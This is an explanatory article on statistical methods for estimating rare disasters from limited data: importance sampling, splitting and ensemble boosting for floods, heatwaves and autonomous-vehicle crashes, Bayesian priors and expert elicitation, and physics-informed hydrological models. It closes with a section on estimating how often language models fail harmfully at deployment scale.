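Suppose the wetness of an earthen levee follows a bell curve, and the levee fails when it is more than 4.26 standard deviations wetter than average, which has a probability of about 0.00001. If the modeler instead draws from a bell curve centered on 4.26, about half of the runs end in failure. A run just above 4.26 gets a weight of about 0.0001, because the new curve produces such values about 9,000 times as often as the real one. Wetter runs get smaller weights. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 480 runs, compared with ten million for plain simulation.

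The method goes wrong if the modeler overlooks one of the ways the event can happen. Suppose the levee also fails when it is 4.26 standard deviations drier than average, because it cracks. The true probability is now 0.00002, but the shifted curve almost never produces a dry levee, so the estimate stays near 0.00001 and its calculated error near 10%. The formula is still correct on average over all possible sets of runs, because a single dry failure would have a weight of at least 700 billion, but no one will run enough simulations to see one.

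Importance sampling suits testing self-driving cars because crashes are so rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, the simulated cars around the test car normally behave like recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers trained the network only on the critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

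In a simulation of a two-lane highway, each test covered 400 meters. The test car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and about once in 310 tests in the more dangerous traffic. Each crash in the dangerous traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million tests in normal traffic but an average of only 91,000 with the network. At a simulated roundabout, the network reduced the number of tests needed from 8.9 million to 3,760.

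Feng and colleagues also found that a badly trained sampler can make a car look safer than it is. When they let the network collect its own training data, simulated crashes became more frequent during training, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a fixed rule. They could detect the error because they had also run about 234 million tests in normal traffic, a step developers would usually want to avoid.

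### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to the event into stages without changing the simulator's random inputs. Suppose a simulated flood must pass five levels, and has a 0.1 chance of passing each level once it has passed any before it. The probability of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

The modeler starts with 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first level. From these 100 saved states, the modeler starts 1,000 new runs with small random differences. About 100 of them reach the second level, and so on. Multiplying the five observed shares gives the probability. In the ideal case, the errors at the five levels are independent, so the relative error is about

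√(5 · (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 · 1,000)) = √0.045 ≈ 21%.

This takes 5,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would need about 2.2 million for the same precision. With only 5,000 runs, plain simulation would have a 95% chance of never producing the event.

Ideally, all the states saved at a level have the same chance of reaching the next one. In practice, some are much more likely to reach it than others, and the modeler may discard those. Suppose the levels measure the height of the river, but the flood happens only if a second storm arrives a week later. If one in 500 of the runs that reach the first level has this storm on the way, there is an 82% chance that none of the 100 saved states has it. All the later runs then start without the storm, and the estimate is zero or far too low.

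How well splitting works depends on the score used to choose which runs to copy and which to stop. For a hot season, the average temperature so far is a good score because it makes up part of the final average. It works badly for a week-long heatwave, which can develop from a pressure pattern that has not yet warmed the region.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a learned weather model to better score which simulations to copy. They trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to simulate 50,000 summers as a reference. They then ran 400 PlaSim simulations through July. At regular intervals, the learned model forecast how hot each simulation would be in early August, and the algorithm copied those with hotter forecasts and stopped others.

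These 400 simulations gave accurate return periods for heatwaves in France and the US Midwest up to 50,000 years, the limit of the reference. Plain simulation with 400 runs was accurate only to about 50 years. Splitting with the current temperature as the score produced almost no heatwaves more extreme than the 100-year one, which falsely suggested that heatwaves had an upper limit.

When the researchers used the learned model alone to generate 50,000 summers, it gave wrong return periods even for heatwaves that happen about once a decade. But the splitting algorithm used it only to rank the simulations. PlaSim's equations produced the heatwaves, and the algorithm's weights corrected for the copying, so a bad ranking would make the estimate less precise without changing its average.

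For a 10,000-year heatwave in the Midwest, the method was more than 100 times as efficient as plain simulation. For France, the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to about 10 for the rarest events. The ranges from generalized Pareto fits to 400 plain runs also included the true return periods, but were up to four times as wide at around 10,000 years.

Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, instead ran the whole splitting procedure inside a learned weather model. For 98 starting dates in the 2022 Atlantic season, they estimated how often a tropical disturbance would become a storm with a central pressure of 975 hPa. The splitting levels were 1000, 987.2, 984.7, 981.2 and 975 hPa. Splitting was typically 14 times as efficient as plain simulation, ranging from 3 times on the most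 active date to 140 times on the quietest.

On average, the splitting estimates were 1.03 times those from a direct count of storms. But both came from the same learned model, so comparing them would not reveal that the model strengthens storms too easily. The model also cannot reproduce hurricanes of Category 3 or above, because its grid points are one degree apart. Schreck and colleagues therefore chose a threshold that corresponds to a strong tropical storm or a weak hurricane, and their results do not show how often the most destructive hurricanes form.

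### Ensemble boosting

Fischer and colleagues used a restarting method called ensemble boosting on the 2021 heatwave. They took extreme events from an existing climate simulation and restarted the model between 5 days and about three weeks before each peak. They ran it at least 100 times from each restart date, changing the starting state by amounts as small as a computer's rounding errors. Because weather is chaotic, the runs drifted apart and some became hotter than the original. The hottest runs exceeded their originals by 1.1 to 4.5°C.

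The restart date matters a great deal. Runs restarted less than a week before the heatwave had too little time to diverge, while most of those restarted more than two weeks before it lost the conditions that had led to it. Going from 100 to 500 runs for one restart date raised the maximum by only 0.1°C. In other regions, the method produced five-day heatwaves 2 to 3°C above the record around Paris and 6 to 7°C above it around Chicago. Fischer and colleagues urge great caution about these figures because they come from one climate model. *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave* applies boosting to ocean temperatures.

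Boosted runs all start from conditions that led to an extreme, so counting the hot ones would greatly overestimate the risk. Bloin-Wibe, Noyelle and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating return periods for extreme events in climate models through Ensemble Boosting*, correct for this by linking them to the original simulation. Let r be the temperature above which they selected events for boosting, and t a higher temperature. Then

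P(above t) = P(above r) · (boosted runs above t)/(boosted runs above r).

Suppose the original simulation exceeds r once in 50 years, 400 boosted runs exceed r, and 10 of those exceed t. The estimated probability of exceeding t in a given year is 1/50 · 10/400 = 1/2,000, or once in 2,000 years.

The formula is a single step of splitting, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that the selected events started from a representative sample of the conditions that can lead to extreme heat. If the worst heatwaves start from a weather pattern that none of the selected events started from, boosting won't produce them.

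Bloin-Wibe and colleagues checked the method against a 4,000-year simulation and got consistent return periods with about a sixth of the computation. They then estimated that a heatwave like the one in 2021 has a return period of about 2,500 years in CESM2 under present-day conditions, with a range of 2,000 to 4,000 years.

Finkel and O'Gorman found a smaller gain in a simplified model of the atmosphere. Their boosted runs estimated extremes about as well as plain simulation with the same amount of computing. They wanted a rule for choosing the restart time, which is harder to set for sudden events such as heavy rain than for heatwaves.

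Boosting can also supply training and test cases. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses 3,600 simulated Paris heatwaves, made by restarting only three original events 100 times on each of 12 different days. The simulations include many variations in intensity but much less variety in the conditions that started the heatwaves.

### Choosing which simulations to run

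Sometimes the modeler already has a large catalog of possible storms, but calculating the damage from each one is slow. *LASSE* (Jiang, Qiu and Ravela, 2025) studies storm tides on the coast of Bangladesh, where embankments protect about 8 million people. It estimates that a full assessment of one site, covering different climate models, scenarios and sea levels, would take 150 million simulations. At 8.8 seconds each on 40 processor cores, that is about 42 years of computing.

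Active learning reduces the number of simulations needed by using a fast statistical model to choose which ones to run next. In one study, researchers had 4,100 artificial cyclones and wanted to find those that would raise the water more than 3 meters above mean sea level. They simulated a random 1% of the storms, trained the fast model on the results, and used it to predict the storm tide for the rest. They then simulated the storms with the highest predicted tides, added the results to the training data, and repeated the process. After they had simulated about 20% of the storms, the fast model's precision reached 100%, meaning that every storm it flagged did exceed the 3-meter threshold.

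A model with high precision can still miss damaging storms. Jiang and colleagues could also tune the search for recall, the share of damaging storms found, but this produced more false alarms. For a town deciding whether its embankments are high enough, missing a damaging storm could matter more than running an unnecessary simulation.

Damaging storms were also fairly common in this test. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about a quarter of the storms in the catalog were damaging, so a random 1% would contain about ten damaging storms. If only one storm in 100,000 were damaging, the first sample would almost certainly contain none. Chang and Sapsis point out that active learning then searches at random until it finds an extreme event.

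### What a learned generator can add

A learned generator, such as a GAN or a diffusion model, needs much less computation to run than a physics-based simulator, but it has to extrapolate when it produces an event outside its training data. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of such models, reports that generators tend to produce typical cases and represent extremes poorly.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generator could produce storms beyond the range of its training data. They trained their model, StormGen, on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. StormGen normally takes the first six hours of a storm and the properties the user wants the storm to have, such as duration and peak intensity, and generates the remaining hours together.

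The researchers removed from the training data 96 stretches of rainfall with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave StormGen the start of each one and used it to generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations matched both the duration and the peak intensity to within a factor of 1.25. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

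StormGen generated 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey from one hour of rainfall around the time of landfall. They lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in Harvey's available record. In two watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median continuation dropped 268 mm of rain in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. One continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The real amount was within the predicted range, but the median prediction was about 60% too high.

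This result is better than the one FourCastNet achieved after training on data without strong cyclones, but the task was easier. The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, from a description based on the storms left in the training data. A forecaster watching the first hour of rain would not know whether to request an extreme storm. The test therefore shows that StormGen can produce plausible storms beyond its training range on request, but it does not show that StormGen can predict when they will happen.

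StormGen also produced close matches for 45% of the most severe 2% of reference storms. An equally large catalog of real storms matched 33%, but the margins of error overlap, so StormGen did about as well as the real storms. Moving recorded storms to new locations, a standard method in flood hydrology, matched only 3%.

The evidence on floods is weaker. Tsao and colleagues report in one passage that extra storms raised the share of withheld flood peaks with a close match from 60% to 76%, and in another that the share rose from 72% to 97%. The extra storms in the detailed test were altered versions of recorded storms, not StormGen's output.

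StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, so the researchers advise treating its output as scenarios, not as additional years of data. The same caution applies to an unbiased generator. Suppose a 40-year record includes a 200-year flood. A generator that reproduces the record perfectly will produce such a flood once every 40 years on average. Generating a million years would give a very precise estimate of that rate, but the rate would still be five times too high, because generating more years adds no information about the true rate.

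Any information beyond the training data has to come from an assumption or from other data. StormGen assumes that rain grows and moves in severe storms much as it does in milder ones. Other generators take the tail of the distribution from extreme value theory. Waymo (2026) built a simulator for its driverless cars by adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, to its own cameras and lidar sensors. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which can contain situations that the cars have never met, much as records from other rivers can contain a flood that the local record lacks. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reported that Waymo's software had driven billions of miles in simulation. These miles can reveal faults, but they are evidence about crash rates only if situations occur as often in simulation as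 they do on real roads.

Some generators can start from a disaster and produce weather that could have led to it. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) used one to produce 1,000 possible 66-hour histories each for the 2021 heatwave, Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Ian. The early weather patterns in these histories varied 84% to 89% as much as those in forecasts started from a fixed beginning. The histories show different ways each event could have developed, according to the generator, but not how often it would happen.

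Estimating a probability from a generator again requires a very large sample or rare-event sampling. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) drew about ten million samples from a learned climate model to establish reference probabilities. With fewer samples, plain sampling produced an example of the most extreme heat in only 2 of 16 attempts. The paper's method steers samples towards the event while the model generates them.

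### The gap between simulator and world

Rare-event sampling reduces random error, but it can't correct an error in the simulator, no matter how many runs are used. Small errors in the simulator matter more in the tail. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve, and a simulator gets the average right but makes the standard deviation 10% too large. If the simulator gives an extreme temperature a probability of 0.00001, the true probability is about 0.0000014, or about a seventh of that.

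The 2,500-year estimate for the 2021 heatwave therefore applies to CESM2's simulated climate, and another climate model might give a very different number. Lancelin and colleagues likewise say they did not test how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves represent real ones.

Modelers can check a simulator against observed events. Jiang and colleagues checked their storm-tide simulator against tide gauges and a historical cyclone, Sidr. Fischer and colleagues compared the weather patterns behind their simulated heatwaves with those of 2021 and found the same kind of high-pressure system and a similar rapid build-up. Comparing weather patterns is useful because a simulator can produce accurate temperatures through an unrealistic mechanism.

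Comparing a model's unaltered forecast with the real event can also reveal a serious error. In Hakim and Agrawal's unaltered forecast of Hurricane Fiona, the pressure stayed at about 976 to 990 hPa, while the real hurricane's was 930 to 935 hPa. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core. A version with a finer grid still produced a severe storm from the altered weather, with a pressure of 929 hPa compared with 919 hPa in the coarser version, but the researchers say the effect of the missing core is unknown.

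Drivers in simulated crashes can behave differently from drivers in real ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared simulated crashes with reconstructions of real crashes in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*. Drivers in real crashes usually brake before impact, but in two earlier crash generators, the cars around the test car mostly kept accelerating and showed almost no emergency response. A test car that does badly in such a simulation may therefore be failing in situations that rarely occur on the road.

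The researchers also measured whether the simulation contained the right mix of crashes. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each crash type's real and simulated shares. If rear-end collisions make up 40% of real crashes and 70% of simulated ones, and all other crashes are counted as one type, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Their own generator, CrashSim, retrieves a similar real crash and adapts it to a new traffic scene. It came closer to the real mix than the two earlier generators. But the comparison depends on recorded crashes, so it can't test how well a generator simulates a kind of crash that is missing from the records.

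Feng and colleagues reduced the gap in another way, by driving a real car on test tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it. The car's movements were real, but its crash rate still depended on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved.

A model that learns from simulations can inherit their errors. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a learned model that imitates a global weather simulator with a 3 km grid, using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. The learned model can produce many more tropical cyclones than the simulator, but if the simulator makes them too weak, a perfect imitation will too. Testing the learned model on more output from the simulator would not reveal this error.

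In the Bangladesh study, the fast model trained on storms from the present climate also did well on storms simulated for 2081 to 2100, with a precision of 82%. But the simulator that supplied the training data and the answers used to test the model kept the sea at its present level. If the sea rose by half a meter, a storm tide of 2.7 meters would reach about 3.2 meters and cross the danger threshold, yet both the simulator and the fast model would class the storm as harmless. Jiang and colleagues note that modelers can add sea-level rise to the results afterwards. Modelers can make this correction because they know what the simulator left out.

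## Adding expert judgement and physical laws

An engineer who knows a valley can rule out some flood risks that can't be ruled out from 40 years of river data without a major flood, because the terrain and the history of nearby rivers are also evidence. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the data, and other methods build it into a learned model.

### Updating on 40 quiet years

A Bayesian modeler starts with a prior for the yearly chance of a flood. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After n years without a flood, Bayes' theorem changes it to Beta(a, b + n), with a mean of

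a/(a + b + n).

The table applies this to three priors. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The third prior is centered on a 200-year event.

| Prior | Mean before the record | Mean after 40 quiet years | 95% upper limit after 40 quiet years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
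| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% | 0.42% | 1.2% |

The highest estimate is almost six times the lowest, but the record is only weak evidence for one over another. The probability of 40 quiet years is 38% if the yearly risk is 2.4%, 61% if it is 1.2%, and 85% if it is 0.42%. The record is stronger evidence against the uniform prior as a whole, which gave 40 quiet years only one chance in 41, mainly because it put half its weight on rates above 50% a year. No one would believe such rates for a large flood.

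It would take about 2,000 more quiet years to bring the first and third estimates within 10% of each other. The first would stay at about twice the second no matter how many quiet years followed.

### Asking experts for a prior

People find it hard to state a whole probability distribution, so analysts usually ask experts for a few quantiles. An expert might put the median for the yearly chance of the flood at 0.35%, with a 5% chance that it is under 0.03% and a 5% chance that it is over 1.5%. Those answers closely match a Beta(1, 199) distribution.

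*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a 2019 study, shows how such a session works. A facilitator first discussed the wording of the questions with the group. Each expert then privately gave the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate, so that no one would follow a colleague.

Experts disagree, and some are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, weights them by their performance on test questions. The analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. For each question, an expert usually gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into these bins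 with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄, the mismatch is

T = 2N · [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The calibration score is the probability, according to a standard approximation, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions and the misses divide evenly between too high and too low. An expert whose 90% ranges miss 2 answers scores 1. The score is 0.62 with 4 misses and 0.006 with 8.

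A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, and the analyst sets the cut-off to maximise that forecast's score on the test questions.

### Does skill on test questions carry over?

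Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared the method with two simpler ones in 45 studies: weighting all experts equally and relying on the single best expert. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 studies and higher than both alternatives in 27. But Cooke and Goossens used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, and scored the results with Cooke's own rule.

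*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used the same collection of studies for a fairer test that set the weights for each question using only the other questions. A Bayesian combination of the experts beat Cooke's method more often than not. Its lead was largest over single experts and smallest over Cooke's method, which suggests that Cooke's weights keep some of their advantage on new questions. But their advantage over equal weights may be small. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. It also cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, whereas a typical panel answers about two dozen questions or fewer.

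Test questions also tend to be related. If an analyst asked about last year's rainfall in ten neighboring valleys, one unusually wet year would make a good expert wrong ten times. In Calleo's simulations, the standard calculation was set to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts but rejected up to 68%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 questions, Calleo estimated that the answers contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

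The questions used to test experts need known answers, so they can't be about a disaster that has never happened, and an expert who judges ordinary floods well may know little about what happens when a dam fails. The test also checks estimates only up to the 95% quantile, while a 200-year flood is at the 99.5% quantile of a river's yearly peaks. Twenty questions are too few to test that level, because the true answer would exceed a perfectly calibrated expert's 99.5% quantile only 0.1 times on average. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking experts about parts of the disaster that do have a record, such as how fast water runs off soaked soil, and calculating the rest, but the calculation has to include every important way the disaster could happen.

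### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

An expert may be able to defend one or two statements about a risk but not a full probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements. Among all the priors that agree with them, it finds the one that gives the least favorable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor has a confidence of θ, before any road tests, that the death rate per mile is no higher than a design goal ε. The cars then drive n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is below a less demanding limit p. The worst prior puts all the good cases exactly at ε, where safe miles support them least. It puts the bad cases just above p, where they are hardest to detect. This gives

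confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal for self-driving cars is a hundredth of the human drivers' death rate, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million without using a prior, and a uniform prior gives almost exactly the same figure.

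The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which is a strong claim about a car that has not yet driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with evidence about simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such systems by conventional methods. If people die during the test, the same initial confidence makes the requirement much stricter. After 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical calculation. A car that met the goal would rarely have so many deaths, so they are strong evidence against it.

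The method also shows how strong the unnoticed assumptions in an ordinary prior can be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers software that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's shutdown system. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will also succeed. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, and assumes the worst-case distribution within each range. Reaching the same confidence then takes between 39,000 and 47,000 successes. Most of the apparent confidence had therefore come from the prior's smooth shape, which no one had justified.

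Moving to new conditions weakens the evidence further. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million safe miles in one city and the company wants to move them to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty the cars need another 19 million safe miles there, and at 80% they need 170 million, more than the first city required. The assessor has no separate belief that the cars meet their goal in the second city, so the old miles help only as far as the assessor trusts the comparison between the cities, and more driving in the first city can't remove doubt about that comparison. In a similar calculation in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 safe tests under old conditions raised confidence about the new ones from 84% to only about 90%, close to a limit set by the prior beliefs.

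Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the average rate.

### Training a network to match an assumed tail

Expert knowledge can also enter while a network is training. Chang and Sapsis developed a method for data that contain no extreme events. The modeler chooses an indicator of extremeness, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on a map, and supplies its probability distribution from theory, other data or a guess. Training then minimizes

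average loss on the data + λ · average gap between predicted and assumed tail quantiles,

where λ sets the importance of the second term.

The network first learns from the data alone. It then makes predictions for a large set of inputs whose correct outputs are unknown, and the program ranks these predictions by the indicator. If, under the assumed distribution, one day in 100 should exceed 150 but the network's corresponding value is 90, training pushes that prediction upward. The program repeats the ranking at intervals as the network changes. Without first learning from the data, the network would rank the days almost at random, and training would then make it predict extreme values for ordinary days.

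The main test used rainfall over part of the southern United States. The network had to turn coarse maps into maps with ten times the detail in each direction. It had 25 years of coarse maps, but matching detailed maps for only 180 days. The assumed tail came from the full 25 years of detailed maps, so it was correct by construction. The new network closely matched the tail of the indicator, which an ordinary network missed completely.

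However, the detailed maps became less accurate. The typical error rose by 8% over all 9,044 days, and by 10% on the 5% of days with the highest peaks. In one example, the network produced extreme rain on a day that had none. The assumed distribution specifies how often extremes should occur, but not when or where. In a simpler test with two inputs, 20 networks trained from different starting weights placed a missing peak at positions scattered by about 4 units, although the true peak was only 2.9 units from the center. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how often a drainage system will overflow than to issuing a warning for a particular town.

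If the assumed tail is wrong, the network learns the wrong tail. Chang and Sapsis tested this with tails ranging from lighter than the true one to much heavier. The error of the maps rose steadily from the lightest tail to the heaviest, by 21% in total. Because the tail that was too light gave the lowest error, a modeler can't find the right tail by picking the one with the smallest map error. They suggest training against a set of plausible tails instead of a single one.

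### Upper limits and conservation laws

Physical laws are safer assumptions than a guessed distribution. For example, the air above a catchment can hold and receive only so much moisture, and meteorologists use this limit to estimate the largest possible rainfall for dam design.

An upper limit alone may do little to narrow estimates of the floods that matter to a town. In the earlier tail example, the flow exceeded 100 cubic meters per second on 1% of days, and a shape parameter of 0.2 gave a 274-year flow of 398. Suppose the valley makes any flow above 500 impossible. If the tail keeps its heavy shape and stops abruptly at 500, the 274-year flow falls only to 377. If the tail is instead a generalized Pareto with the same scale that thins out smoothly to zero at 500, the 274-year flow is 217. The modeler therefore also needs to know how the tail approaches the limit.

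Conservation laws constrain every prediction, including ordinary ones. For a catchment that exchanges no groundwater with its neighbors,

rain and snow = evaporation + river flow + change in stored water.

In a model that obeys this equation, extra rain has to evaporate, stay in the catchment or reach the river. In a common type of hybrid model, a neural network sets the parameters of a conventional model, which represents the catchment as connected buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater. The conventional model then calculates the flow, so the output doesn't have the fixed upper limit that an LSTM's has.

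### Hybrid models on extreme floods

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps in 531 US river basins. It compared an LSTM, a bucket model called HBV, and a hybrid in which an LSTM controlled 16 copies of HBV. It trained the models only on years in which the river stayed below its 5-year flood level, then tested them on years with larger floods.

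The LSTM had the best median score over the whole test period, 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. For floods above the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally accurate. The differences between them were smaller than the differences between training runs of the same model. On the rarest floods, all three models had typical errors close to 60%.

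The hybrid did better in a group of wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, where the LSTM's ceiling of 84 mm a day was too low. Seven of the ten basins there with the largest errors had floods above that ceiling. This test exaggerates the problem, because a developer would normally include the large floods in training, which would raise the ceiling.

Two faults limited the hybrid. In some floods there was enough rain, but HBV has no fast route for surface runoff, so it passed the water through its buckets too slowly and flattened the peak. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think this also explains why the LSTM did better in dry basins, where short, intense storms cause much of the runoff. In other floods, more water left the catchment than the rainfall data recorded entering it. The gauges may have missed some rain, or melting snow may have added water that HBV failed to represent. A model that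 conserves water can't add what its inputs leave out, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct for gauges that consistently read too low.

A newer hybrid, presented in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026), addresses the first fault by adding a fast route for rain that falls too quickly to soak into the ground. The addition barely changed average scores, but it reduced errors at flood peaks for every return period, most in small, dry basins. For floods at or above the 100-year level, the hybrid's peak error was 34% lower than an hourly LSTM's, and its typical timing error was 3 hours instead of 5.5. The LSTM still had a slightly higher overall score, 0.726 against 0.710.

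Some of the 34% may come from better rainfall data, since the two models used different weather datasets. Different data can't explain the gain from the fast route, because Yang and colleagues compared two versions of their own model on the same data. That gain is also more informative, because both versions conserved water, so the improvement came from a better description of how water reaches the river.

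Adding physics at the wrong point in a model may not improve its predictions of extremes. Kapoor and Chandra (2025), in *QDeepGR4J*, report that their earlier hybrid model improved accuracy overall but did poorly on extreme flows. In that design, a conventional model tracked the water in the soil and a neural network turned the result into river flow. Because the network came last, the water balance didn't constrain the final prediction.

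### When a precise number hides ignorance

The main objection to priors is that they can make an opinion look like data. With the Beta(1, 199) prior, 40 quiet years give a risk of 0.42% and an upper limit of 1.2%. With a uniform prior, 238 quiet years would give exactly the same distribution. Someone who sees only the result can't tell whether it came from 238 years of measurements or from 40 years and an expert's opinion. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) also questions the choice of any particular mathematical form for the prior when there is little or no failure data, because the data can't correct that choice.

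One reply is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors and reports all the results. Suppose a town can prevent the flood by building a wall. On average, the wall is worth building if the yearly risk times the damage exceeds the wall's yearly cost. With the uniform prior, the damage must be more than 42 times the yearly cost. With the Jeffreys prior it must be more than 82 times, and with Beta(1, 199) more than 240 times. If the flood would cause damage of 500 times the yearly cost, the town should build under all three priors, so the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. At 100 times, the town should build under the first two priors but not the third, and it should be told before voting that the decision depends on the prior.

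Three priors may still leave out a reasonable view, so a modeler can use a whole range, such as every prior of the form Beta(1, b) with a mean between 0.1% and 5%. After 40 quiet years, the means run from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the top of the range has fallen while the bottom has barely changed. A cautious town could plan for 1.7%, choosing the action with the best worst case. But that figure depends on the 5% limit someone chose, and a higher limit would raise it. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same weakness, since the required mileage for self-driving cars depends heavily on the initial confidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for very demanding safety targets, the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result. The method's advantage is that it reduces those beliefs to a few statements that others can check and dispute.

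Decision makers can also choose actions that do less harm if the prior turns out to be wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal to release self-driving cars in stages. Each stage depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of no failures over a limited period, and safe driving in one stage helps justify the next. Similarly, a town can build its levee on a base wide enough to support a taller one later.

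## Estimating rare failures of language models from limited testing

Releasing a system in stages only helps if its failures are common enough to show up in the early stages, and a language model's failures may not be. These models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer the same request safely a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. Unlike a hydrologist studying a river, a developer can rerun the system to collect more data. But tests usually cover thousands or perhaps millions of queries, while a widely used model receives billions.

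### From ten thousand tests to a billion queries

Suppose a model fails on one query in ten million. The expected number of failures is then the number of queries divided by ten million. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure follows from the same calculation as for the 200-year flood.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
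| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

If a model fails once in 10 million queries, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly see no failure, yet the model will fail about 100 times in a billion queries. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which would mean about 250 failures a day at this rate. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events no one saw during development are likely to become prominent after release because the models are used at such scale.

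By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, which would allow 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Lowering that upper bound to one in ten million takes 30 million tests without a failure. Published safety tests can be much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs, so the true rate could still be about 0.1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives a much smaller upper bound of 5.3 in a million for models that made no errors on a type of question, which would still allow 5,300 failures in a billion queries.

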